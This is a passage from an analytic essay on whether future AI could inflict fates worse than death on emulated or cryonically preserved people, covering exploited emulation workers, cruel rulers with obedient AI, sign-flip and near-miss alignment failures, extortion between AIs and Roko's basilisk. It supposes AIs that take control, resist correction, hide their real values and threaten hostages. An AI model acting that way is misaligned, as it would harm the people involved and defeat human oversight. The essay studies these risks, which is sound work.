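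Evidence about poor people today gives Hanson some support. A study in Calcutta found that slum residents were less satisfied with life than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect, and that they took pleasure in their families and in prayer. Sotala and Gloor point out that the study mostly measured satisfaction, and that people can judge their lives satisfactory while still feeling a great deal of distress. The comparison is also loose because a temporary copy has no evening at home to look forward to. But an employer could start every shift from the same rested and cheerful copy, so that no worker had more than one day of boredom.

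The workers' freedom matters more than their pay. Dull work for low pay is not a worse-than-death outcome if the worker can stop running whenever it likes, but an emulation that belongs to its employer may not have that choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to slavery, where slaveholders permitted much of the suffering, apart from punishments, because they gave their victims no moral weight. It adds that owners will probably use minds that do the same work without suffering if such minds can be made, but that some owners will not make the effort if this is difficult.

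Few preserved people would be attractive as workers. Many are old, their skills will be out of date, and they would compete with volunteers whom employers had picked from a whole population. They might be in demand during the first years of emulation, because early scanning would probably destroy the brain. Living volunteers might then be scarce, while a storage facility would hold brains whose owners had already died. Even that demand might not last long. The essayist Ben West has argued that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy", and that they stop when something more efficient comes along, as when machines reduced the demand for forced labour. Purpose-built AI could also reduce the demand for emulations, and it may well arrive before them.

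### Brain files in careless or bored hands

People might also run a preserved mind just because they could. In *Recreational Cryonics*, the LessWrong user topynate (2014) imagined a society in which brain files were open to "all-and-sundry" and anyone could run a stored person on a whim. The idea came partly from a short story by Greg Egan. One commenter gave this risk as their main reason for not signing up for cryonics, and said people had been discussing it for at least a decade.

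The scenario requires brain files to leak or go on sale, hardware to be cheap, and the law to ignore what owners do with the files. Most hobbyists would not need a real person. Sotala and Gloor worry about game worlds full of conscious characters, since players of today's games routinely kill thousands of opponents. But a game needs only characters who behave convincingly, and leaving out the feelings would be simpler. A collector or a person with a grudge might insist on someone from the past.

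Carelessness could do serious harm. A hobbyist who left a fast-running emulation alone in an empty virtual room over a weekend could put it through years of isolation. Running a mind that fast would use a lot of computing power, so the hobbyist would have some reason to notice.

Topynate thought such a society could not last. If ordinary people had that much computing power, somebody would use it to build an AI that took control, and the fate of the brain files would then depend on the AI. Topynate then asked whether an unfriendly AI might run people as a form of play. Undirected play has helped humans make discoveries, and no agent can know in advance which ideas will be useful, so topynate expected any rational agent to spend at least a little of its resources on play.

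One example is an AI that carries out every thought experiment people have ever recorded. Topynate assumes 10 billion people with 1,000 ideas each, and 10³⁰ computing operations per idea, or 10⁴³ in total. Topynate estimates that a 10,000-tonne computer working far below the physical limits could finish them in one second.

This shows that such an AI could do this with trivial effort, but not that it would have any reason to. One commenter thought that an AI would find copies of itself much more engaging than humans. Another argued that play helps people escape boredom and fixed habits of thought, weaknesses that an AI need not have. A third compared the fear to a child's dread of a new school, where some children are bullied but most grow up normally. That may be a fair reply to someone who assumes the worst about future society, but an uploaded mind, unlike a schoolchild, could not get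 away from whoever controlled its file.

### Cruelty and punishment

A sadist is more dangerous than an employer or a researcher because the sadist wants the suffering itself, so it never gets in the way. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, ask what would happen if such a person controlled advanced technology. They focus on sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), which tend to occur together. They argue that people with these traits may be overrepresented among leaders because they often crave power and some of the traits help them get it. Their worst case is a ruler like Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AI and can upload minds, including his own, and so could rule forever with nobody left to restrain him.

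Althaus and Baumann say they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders increase the broader risks they discuss, such as great-power war. They acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that instability and extremist ideas may explain more than personality does. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the reading group quoted, doubts the picture of an evil genius with an army of robots, because such a person would need technical brilliance, a loyal and secretive team, and a lot of luck. His objection is weaker against a head of state, who could take over an AI that other people had built.

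A ruler who enjoys cruelty in general would not need preserved people, since other victims would be within reach. A preserved person would be at particular risk only if the ruler knew who they were and hated them, or wanted victims with real pasts. The first people to be emulated could also be cruel, and might then gain power over later emulations. Althaus and Baumann therefore want anyone who runs the first emulations to screen candidates for malevolence, although a clever and dishonest person could fool any existing test.

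Revenge depends far more on who the victim is. Althaus distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good. A mind made for the purpose has done nothing to deserve punishment, but a preserved person has a past, which later generations may judge by standards that nobody held at the time. Yudkowsky's hope for revival was that moral standards would keep improving. This could count against us if people came to see eating factory-farmed meat as we now see owning slaves.

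Revenge would harm preserved people only if a future society regarded ordinary people of our time as guilty and wanted to revive them for punishment. People today condemn slaveholders without wishing to bring them back for trial. Societies have sometimes punished the dead, as when the English Parliament had Oliver Cromwell's body dug up and hanged in 1661, but Cromwell was a famous political enemy who had died less than three years earlier. An unknown person revived after centuries would be a much less likely target.

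*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which David Althaus posted in February 2026, includes a survey of 1,084 people that gives some idea of how common extreme views on punishment are. Respondents counted as holding such a view if they agreed that people should create hell to punish the evil if it did not exist, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

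Requiring three consistent answers removes some careless responses. But if the sample was spread evenly over those six countries, each had only about 180 respondents, and a result of 12% could be off by about five percentage points. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers, and they were probably thinking of murderers and tyrants rather than ordinary people from an earlier century.

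Althaus is most worried about fanatics, meaning people who are completely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil camps, and will use any means to win. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to them, but adds that they now control only a small share of the world economy and are bad at building broad coalitions. One commenter objected that confident mainstream ideologies cause mass killing too, citing Indonesia in 1965–66, where between 500,000 and a million people died in killings that Western powers encouraged. If the commenter is right, a dangerous government might not look fanatical beforehand.

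More time to think might not change people's minds about punishment. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes two serious theologians, Thomas Aquinas and Jonathan Edwards, who taught that the saved would be happier for seeing the damned punished. An AI might also learn vengefulness from people. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this possibility and cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced hostile messages in 2023, as an example of a system imitating human vindictiveness. Producing such messages, however, is very different from having a lasting wish to punish anyone.

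An AI that does exactly what its operator wants makes things worse when the operator is cruel or vengeful. Althaus remarks that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won’t usher in utopia", and suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics using obedient AI rather than from AI that has escaped control. Even well-meaning developers could allow something similar. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers telling an AI to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Most owners might do no harm, but with billions of them, some would almost certainly be cruel, and the AI would have no instruction to stop them.

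## The view that an almost friendly AI is the most dangerous kind

An AI might cause great suffering even if nobody involved wished anyone harm. Its makers might try to give it human values and almost succeed, leaving it with goals that are about people but get something important wrong. If that error causes great suffering, the result is a near miss. Some writers think a near miss could be worse than not trying to give the AI human values, since an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would probably just kill them.

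Nobody has built an AI with a complete set of human values, or knows how to, so the argument relies on thought experiments. Most of them imagine an extremely powerful system acting on a single explicit goal.

### Human values and their opposite

Writers on this subject use V for a utility function that would capture human values perfectly, giving higher numbers to futures that people would think better on reflection. People disagree so much that there may be no single V, but the idea makes the argument easier to follow. The function −V is V with the sign of every number reversed.

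Suppose a utility function V assigns 100 to a future in which people flourish, 0 to one in which everyone is dead, and −1,000 to one in which everyone lives in endless misery. An AI that maximises V chooses the flourishing. Under −V the values are −100, 0 and 1,000, so an AI that maximises −V chooses the misery. A paperclip maximiser has neither goal and would probably kill everyone, which would be a catastrophe but would leave nobody to suffer. An AI maximising −V would keep people alive to make them suffer, and might revive preserved people for the same reason.

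Yudkowsky calls an AI outcome worse than a quick death for everyone a hyperexistential catastrophe. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* explains how trying to build a friendly AI could make one more likely. Very few possible goals single out the futures that people most dread, so an AI with an arbitrary goal would almost certainly miss them. An AI that contains a full measure of human values could identify those futures, because they score lowest on that measure. One small error could make the AI seek the lowest score instead of the highest.

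Designers would find it hard to teach an AI only the pleasant half of human values. A commenter under the Arbital article pointed out that value is mostly relative. To learn whether someone values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that state with being in pain, so it learns about both.

The danger arises when knowledge of what people dread is part of an AI's goal, because an error there can change what the AI tries to bring about. Any highly capable AI could work out what people dread by reading what they have written, but a pure paperclip maximiser would have little use for that knowledge.

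### Tomasik's two cases

Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering about preventing large-scale suffering, illustrates near misses with two cases he calls SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds. He considers both too simple to be realistic.

In the SignFlip scenario, people tell an AI with a perfect representation of V to maximise it. A cosmic ray hits the computer and reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −V in every galaxy it can reach. Computer memory that corrects such errors already exists, and Tomasik is slightly more worried about human mistakes, like the missing minus signs that made some of his college physics answers wrong. Separate teams could guard against such mistakes by specifying the goal independently.

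Tomasik illustrates the danger of a near miss with a typo from the 2016 American presidential election. Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, received an email from hackers posing as Google. A member of the campaign's IT staff meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and added that Podesta should change his password immediately. The hackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm, and that the actual reply was dangerous because it was almost perfect.

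In the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter argued that a sign error could produce the worst possible future only if the AI had a correct description of what people value and pursued it competently, with only one bit wrong. The commenter put the chance near zero. Someone else replied that a bug had already done much the same to a small language model, though that system had no power to hurt anyone.

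In the MisconfiguredMinds scenario, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or other mental illness. Tomasik expects the suffering to be vastly less dense than in SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering.

Better values can make either case worse. If more people come to believe that insects matter and that belief becomes part of V, an AI with a flipped sign will make insects suffer too. If V gives no weight to people in storage, neither does −V, and the AI leaves them alone unless it has some other use for them. But if V includes reviving them to good lives, an AI with −V would aim to revive them to bad ones. In MisconfiguredMinds, an AI that believed only biological minds could suffer or be happy would make fewer damaged minds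 than one that believed software minds could too, since software minds might take far fewer resources to run.

No simple set of values is safest both after a sign flip and in MisconfiguredMinds. An AI that cared only about creating happiness would leave the universe empty of happiness if its sign flipped, but would have no reason to create suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds, the same AI would fill the universe with damaged minds. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would avoid that mistake by making no new minds, and presumably by reviving nobody, but it would be among the worst if its sign flipped.

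### An AI that wants revived people to be happy

MisconfiguredMinds applies easily to preserved people, although Tomasik does not mention them. An indifferent AI would let their brains thaw. An AI that wanted people to be alive and happy, but misunderstood happiness, would have a good reason to revive them and would then give them whatever it had mistaken for happiness.

The AI might judge happiness by what people say, and adjust a distressed emulation until it reported feeling well. It might rely on a pattern of brain activity that usually accompanies contentment, and hold that pattern steady whatever else the person was feeling. When it repaired a damaged brain, it might fill the gaps with features of an average brain and leave the person permanently confused about their own past. It might also treat a request to stop as a symptom to cure, which would be the most serious mistake because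 the person could then not escape the others.

A powerful AI with a nearly correct idea of happiness can still choose a very bad option if it searches for the highest score. Suppose it compares 1,000 ways of running a revived person and scores 999 of them accurately. The best of these gives the person a well-being of 8. The remaining option gives a well-being of −5, but the AI overrates it by 20 points, so it scores 15 and the AI chooses it. A human carer with the same mistaken idea might never come across that option, but an AI that searched thoroughly would find it.

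Many mistaken ideas of happiness would lead to lives that were strange or limited but still worth living. An AI that cared about people might notice their distress and let them correct the AI's mistake. To make life worse than death, it would have to get happiness badly wrong, resist correction and refuse to let anyone opt out. Nobody has shown how likely that combination is.

Human attempts to help sometimes fail in a similar way. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, and traders now trap animals to sell them for release. The animals are often kept in appalling conditions, and hunters may catch them again. If people didn't care about animals, this trade wouldn't exist. Tomasik uses the example to show that near misses are not pure speculation, but he presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes.

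### How the risk changes with alignment work

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, the idea in economics that a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and raises the most somewhere in between. He assumes that without any alignment work, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser, and near-miss risk would be close to zero. Perfect alignment would also bring the risk to zero. The risk peaks somewhere between the two, so more research could raise or lower it depending on which side of the peak we are on.

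A near miss requires an AI whose goals involve people but are wrong. In a simple model, the chance of such goals rises and then falls as alignment improves. Let x measure progress in alignment from 0 to 1, and suppose x is both the chance that the AI's goals involve people and the chance that goals involving people are right. The chance that the goals involve people but are wrong is then x × (1 − x), which is 16% when x is 0.2, 25% when x is 0.5 and 9% when x is 0.9.

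The rising part of the curve may not apply to the AI that people are building. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* Everyone wants an AI to do what they want, including people who never think about long-term risks, so Byrnes expects even the most obvious methods to produce goals at least vaguely related to human wishes. He pictures a dartboard where the bullseye is very good, some other areas are very bad, and a dart that misses the board scores nothing. If missing the board is unlikely, better aim should help. In the simple model, the chance of goals involving people would then already be near 1, so the risk would fall steadily as developers get better at making those goals right.

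Byrnes allowed that some kinds of AI might still end up with random goals. Even if none did, the person who started the discussion doubted that getting better at giving AI human values would reduce suffering, because an AI closer to human values might create far more conscious beings. If that improvement cut the chance of failure from 40% to 20% but made each failure three times as harmful, the expected harm would rise by half.

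Near-miss risk falls to zero when an AI's goals exactly match people's values, but those values may themselves permit a great deal of suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make our moral blind spots permanent. Emulations would be at risk if their welfare were one of those blind spots.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

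Tomasik offers a calculation for people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain perhaps a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal is flipped, it will create as much suffering as possible.

On a scale where the greatest possible amount of suffering is 1, the default is 0.000001. If an AI that would otherwise abolish all suffering has a chance p of a flipped sign, expected suffering is p, which is worse than the default whenever p is above one in a million. At one in 100,000, expected suffering would be ten times the default.

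The threshold depends on how much suffering the future would contain by default, and the figure of a millionth is only an illustration. If the default were 1% of all possible suffering, opposing suffering would do more harm than good only if the chance of a flip exceeded 1%. If the AI could remove only half of the default suffering, the threshold would fall by about half.

The chance that matters is also much smaller than the chance of a programming mistake, because the mistake has to survive testing and end up in an AI that nobody can stop. If one project in 1,000 made the mistake, testing missed one such mistake in 1,000, and one in ten of those produced an unstoppable AI, the chance would be one in 10 million, which is below Tomasik's threshold. If testing missed one mistake in 50 instead, the chance would be two in a million, which is above it. Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately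 enough to know whether the real chance is above or below the threshold.

The calculation also leaves out everything good about the future. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight might assign −1 to a future with the most suffering possible, 0 to an empty one and 1 to one with the most happiness possible. If the alternative to alignment is an empty future, and alignment works whenever the sign does not flip, that person should favour trying to align the AI as long as the chance of a flip is below 50%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about values, and better estimates of the danger would not settle it.

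Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering does a lot of good among people who can study these questions, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI. He thinks people worried about near misses could do more by studying how to avoid them than by pushing for more or less alignment research in general.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other failures. His curve leaves out the suffering that a paperclip maximiser or a fully aligned AI might cause. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the most intense pain, whereas a paperclip maximiser that found simulated people useful would have no such inhibition. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create much less of it than an aligned AI would. But errors close to SignFlip would be so terrible that they could outweigh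 these considerations even if they were very unlikely. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

### Threats against an AI that cares

An AI with exactly the right values could still endanger people, because others could threaten what it cares about. Suppose a powerful AI that does not care about people holds some emulations and demands 10 units of resources from a powerful AI that does, in return for not harming them. Carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit of the first AI's resources, and the second AI would consider the harm as bad as losing 100.

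| What happens | Caring AI | Uncaring AI |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the caring AI pays | −10 | 10 |
| Threat and refusal, but no harm | 0 | 0 |
| Threat and refusal, then harm | −100 | −1 |

If the caring AI believes the threat, it will be tempted to give in, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. A paperclip maximiser would lose nothing if the emulations were harmed, so threatening it with this would be pointless. Arbital adds that an AI with a full representation of V could identify the lowest point of V as the most effective threat against it. Extortion could therefore lead to the same terrible outcomes as a flipped sign, even if every AI involved worked as its makers intended.

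LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, an article about the thought experiment of that name, gives the usual reply, which is that an agent should verifiably commit to never giving in to threats. Threatening such an agent gains nothing, and carrying out the threat takes resources, so nobody has a reason to threaten it. Yudkowsky describes a softer policy for two people dividing $10, where both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the other person demands $6 instead of a fair $5, he agrees slightly less than five times out of six. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other person would do better to ask for $5.

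These policies work only if the threatener believes the caring AI will follow them. In the example, an AI that always carried out its threats would profit on average if the chance of payment were above one in 11, or about 9%, so a small doubt about the caring AI's resolve could be enough. An AI that hides its real values to protect itself may also find it hard to prove that it never yields. The threatener might also carry out its threat because it was badly designed, wanted a reputation that would help it threaten others, or had committed itself before learning what kind of agent it faced. The emulations would then suffer because of a policy meant to protect them.

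Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI might have reason to alter its utility function to resist blackmail or to engage in it. An AI that visibly stopped caring about emulations would be hard to blackmail with threats against them, but would also have no reason to rescue them. One proposal, the surrogate goal, tries to avoid this by giving the AI something harmless that others can threaten instead.

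Extortion would endanger preserved people only under fairly specific conditions. At least two powerful AIs would have to exist, one that cared about people and one that controlled stored brains or scans. The caring AI would also need reason to believe emulations made from them were conscious. If it cared about all conscious minds equally, the other AI could threaten newly made ones and would not need anyone from storage. Preserved people would be especially useful as hostages if the caring AI gave extra weight to people who had really lived.

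Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about an AI threatening people who lived before it existed. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI acting on human values might punish people who had known it was possible but had not done all they could to help create it. People who predicted this would supposedly work harder to build the AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that most people on the forum rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone cannot change the past and only wastes resources. Some theories of decision-making allow agents to cooperate across time without communicating, but only if they know each other's reasoning in detail. Yudkowsky has said that nobody on Earth knows enough to get blackmailed in this way even if they tried. An AI would also gain more by letting people believe in the threat and never carrying it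 out, and people can refuse to act on it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made it famous and led outsiders to think that the forum believed the argument. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* calls the standard objections inconclusive, and LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has formally solved the problem of blackmail between agents that follow these theories. But these gaps in the theory give no positive reason to think that learning about the argument has put anyone in danger.

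### Whether partial safety makes failure worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more general case that safety work could backfire in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones while a fall from much higher could kill her.

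Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Their premises are that a serious failure will happen at some point, that we should expect the result to be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. If we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, it follows that we shouldn't adopt such measures. They present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not obviously make the instruments more dangerous later.

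Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends on how powerful an AI is, while Tomasik's depends on how closely its goals resemble ours. The two arguments overlap where failure could be worse than extinction. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make a fall any worse. But Cappelen and colleagues note in passing that the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could do worse things than kill everyone. Preserved people could be given a life worse than death only if AI failed after it had become able to revive them.

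Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas causing damage requires hardly any. Even if AI improved safety as much as it increased danger, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a single bad period could be disastrous.

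This reply is weaker if safety measures can prevent failure altogether. If the first failure is certain, a measure that raises its expected harm from 10 to 50 is a mistake. But if the measure also cuts the chance of any failure to 10%, overall expected harm falls to 5. The argument therefore depends heavily on failure being certain or nearly certain. One commenter on a forum post of the paper asked whether this was assuming the conclusion.

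Another objection is that people could reduce the damage instead of trying to prevent the failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral for a virus that an AI is about to release. But they doubt that such measures would be enough against a very powerful system, and argue that spreading failures over a wider range of dates can increase the harm. If harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of harm. An even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but causes 125 units on average. They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, like handles fixed to the rock, and that these could be a great idea.

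A broader reply is that the first failure isn't all that matters. A small disaster might teach people how to avoid a larger one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Preventing an early disaster could be worthwhile even if a later one is unavoidable. If a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the town will then be attacked first. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the terrorist but doubt that anyone can be so sure about AI. An AI that seemed safe might attract more investment and bring the final disaster forward, or a superintelligent one might ignore us. They agree that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

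The comparison with chalk also leaves out the option of stopping the climb. As a commenter under the same post objected, the main safety measure Yudkowsky and others now argue for is a halt to AI development. If a halt held, AI would not become more powerful before failing.

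## The view that aligning AI lowers the risk

A halt to AI development would protect preserved people only while it lasted. If powerful AI will arrive eventually, an AI that shares human values would clearly treat them best. People who hold this view accept that alignment can fail. They add that an AI that cared about people could also protect them from anyone else who might harm them, which a halt could not do.

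Sotala and Gloor call superintelligence a possible cure for s-risks as well as a possible cause. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala suggests that an AI aligned with humanity's values might be able to prevent all s-risks.

### What an aligned AI could do

Unlike an indifferent AI, an AI that cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid creating it. Lukas Gloor expects that such an AI might still run simulations or use workers that could feel, but would accept fewer or cruder simulations and choose workers that were happy most of the time. Sotala says in the interview that people allow factory farming but many also campaign against it, whereas nobody would be in a position to object if an AI without anything like empathy ran the world.

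An aligned AI could also stop people and other AIs from mistreating minds. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence in that position could prevent almost any outcome that conflicted with its goals. They think the other routes to a singleton, such as a world government, are unlikely to succeed soon.

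Good intentions may not be enough when power is divided among many parties. For example, nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. Sotala and Gloor also cite the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that some things, such as domesticating an animal, succeed only if many conditions are met at once. If good societies are like that, unplanned change will damage them more often than it improves them. The comparison with animals is loose, and Sotala and Gloor say only that their reasoning suggests a bad outcome, not that it guarantees one.

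A single authority is not automatically safer for a person in storage. Suppose 20 independent organisations hold preserved people, and each has a 5% chance of allowing serious mistreatment. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If a single authority with the same 5% risk held everyone instead, the chance would fall to 5%, but its failure could affect everyone, and nobody outside could intervene. Each preserved person faces a 5% chance either way, unless copies of their scan have spread. They gain only if the single authority is more trustworthy than the average holder, or if it can take scans away from bad holders.

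Protection on this scale would require knowing what runs on other people's computers. An AI that inspected every machine for mistreated emulations could also read the thoughts of every emulation it found. A revived person might want the AI to check only for distress and keep everything else private.

Nobody can ask a person whose brain is in storage whether they want to wake up, but an aligned AI could follow instructions they had left, or wake them briefly, explain the situation and let them decide. It could also run them slowly enough for a helper to keep up, refuse to copy them without permission, and give them a reliable way to stop.

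Having a way to stop matters because people differ so much about what makes life unbearable that no AI could set one threshold for everybody. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Many of them were judging conditions they had not experienced, and some people who live with those conditions are glad to be alive.

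Letting people exit immediately is risky because someone who has just woken after a century may panic within minutes and ask to stop. If the AI deleted them at once, it might end a life they would have valued a week later, but if it always waited, it could keep someone in misery. It could pause the emulation instead, though somebody would still have to decide whether to restart it.

Finally, alignment could remove some of the reasons for cruelty. Competing powers may work their emulations harder because their rivals do, or threaten to harm emulations to get what they want. Those tactics would no longer be useful if an aligned AI had no serious rivals, or if several powers could enforce an agreement. An aligned AI that was only one power among several would not bring this benefit on its own, and its concern for people would expose it to extortion.

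### The case for people who care most about suffering

Gloor has also asked whether people whose main aim is to prevent suffering should support alignment work. In his example, there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues as it is and a 10% chance that suffering spreads through space. If the second future contained a million times as much suffering as the first, making it one percentage point less likely would prevent, on average, 100,000 times as much suffering as replacing the first with a paradise.

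This argument leaves such people with little reason of their own to prevent human extinction, because extinct humans cannot spread suffering through space. But an AI that killed everyone, unlike a pandemic, could itself colonise space and cause suffering there. On Tomasik's curve, near-miss risk is close to zero if nobody works on alignment, but in Gloor's view total suffering could still be enormous.

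The argument is less reassuring to a preserved person worried about their own future, because most of the minds that alignment would spare are ones the AI would have created for its own purposes.

Gloor takes near misses seriously. He considers alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they deliberately try to avoid them. He expects many researchers to prefer cautious methods anyway, since several layers of protection are sensible when a problem is complex and unfamiliar. He particularly favours AI that people can correct, and early systems that are not designed to contain a complete account of human values.

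He also opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to flourish and people who mainly want to prevent suffering can both support careful AI development, and they would gain little from fighting each other. He especially favors policy work to prevent an arms race, because developers in a race have less time to find their mistakes.

### An AI that obeys its owner

This section has so far used "aligned" to mean that an AI cares about people in general. But companies mostly train AI to do what customers ask, such as writing emails or fixing code, and to refuse some harmful requests. Customers pay for this, and it is easier to teach than caring about people in general, because developers can collect thousands of examples of good emails but nobody can supply examples of a just society.

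With such an AI, an emulation would have to rely on the owner's decency, the law, and whatever the developer had trained the AI to refuse. A preservation organisation that kept its promises could use the AI to look after the storage facility and carry out each client's instructions exactly. If the organisation went bankrupt and sold its scans, the same AI would obey the buyer just as reliably, even if the buyer was cruel. Trained refusals would help only if the developer regarded mistreating an emulation as harmful, and a buyer could retrain the model to stop refusing if it was openly available.

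Solving this kind of alignment would therefore leave the problem of digital minds' welfare largely unsolved, even if every owner meant well. An obedient AI will treat emulations well only if somebody wants it to. An owner might ask for a job to be done as cheaply as possible without thinking about how. An AI working as intended might then use emulations and never let them rest, because nothing in its instructions or training gave their welfare any weight.

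Alignment could also be a form of mistreatment. Some philosophers argue that if an AI has interests, the methods developers use to align it could wrong it, for example by deceiving it, destroying it or making it suffer. Using those methods on a revived person would be even more troubling. If an owner edited an emulated person until they were perfectly loyal, the owner would have an aligned worker, but that person might no longer be able to object to what the owner had done to them.

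### An AI with present human values

If an AI had learned the values most people hold today, its treatment of emulations would not depend on one owner's goodwill. Most people dislike needless cruelty, and they would sympathise much more easily with an emulation that could speak and remember its children than with a chicken. That sympathy would be the emulation's main protection, provided the AI recognised it as a person.

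Aligning AI might not lower the risk. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that morality evolved to help people cooperate within their own group and compete with everyone else. Software copies of people who died a century ago could easily count as outsiders. Sotala and Gloor also imagine an AI that cares only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like human ones. Whether it cared about an emulation might depend on whether its idea of a human required a living body.

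An AI aligned with people's present values would also copy their failings. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whom Sotala and Gloor quote, describe people as biased towards the near future, numb to the suffering of large numbers, and weak in their sense of responsibility for harm they allow rather than cause. An AI with these failings would be worst at protecting people who were distant, numerous and easy to ignore, which could include emulations in a data centre that nobody visited. It would also share the common wish to see wrongdoers suffer, and a powerful AI could prolong a punishment far beyond a human lifetime.

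Neglect can cause great suffering even where nobody wants it. Jonathan Leighton, executive director of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, gives the example of dying patients who are denied morphine in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*. In July 2026 he and David Veldran announced *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper arguing that AI governance has largely overlooked the danger of large-scale, intense suffering.

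Leighton and Veldran divide the danger into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI whose goals match flawed human values. They emphasize the third, in which technically successful alignment locks in society's moral blind spots. Their examples include an AI that expands factory farming, one that copies lives containing severe and lasting suffering, and one that creates suffering digital minds as a by-product of its work or as a strategy in a conflict.

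An obedient AI may neglect digital minds because nobody asked it to consider them. The AI that Leighton and Veldran describe has a different problem, which is that it has learned society's values and those values give suffering too little priority. Training it more accurately on present values would not help.

The paper recommends that policymakers and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. Another proposal, *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, calls for a research field on governing AI to reduce suffering, though not necessarily excluding other moral concerns.

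Some of these recommendations are hard to combine. Human control makes it easier to correct an AI with bad values, but it also leaves AI in the hands of people who may misuse it, so much depends on whether those people are "responsible". Giving priority to suffering also needs a limit, because an AI that cared only about ending suffering could do so by killing everyone, and preserved people would then never be revived. Leighton and Veldran list this "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life among the risks.

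### An AI that follows what people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

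Yudkowsky uses Fred again to show how reflection could deal with hatred. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the decision, so it does not count the killing as something Fred wants.

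Hatred might also cancel out when everyone's wishes are added up. In Belfast, Catholics and Protestants who hated each other wanted opposite things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes supported each other. The total would therefore tend to favour kindness over revenge.

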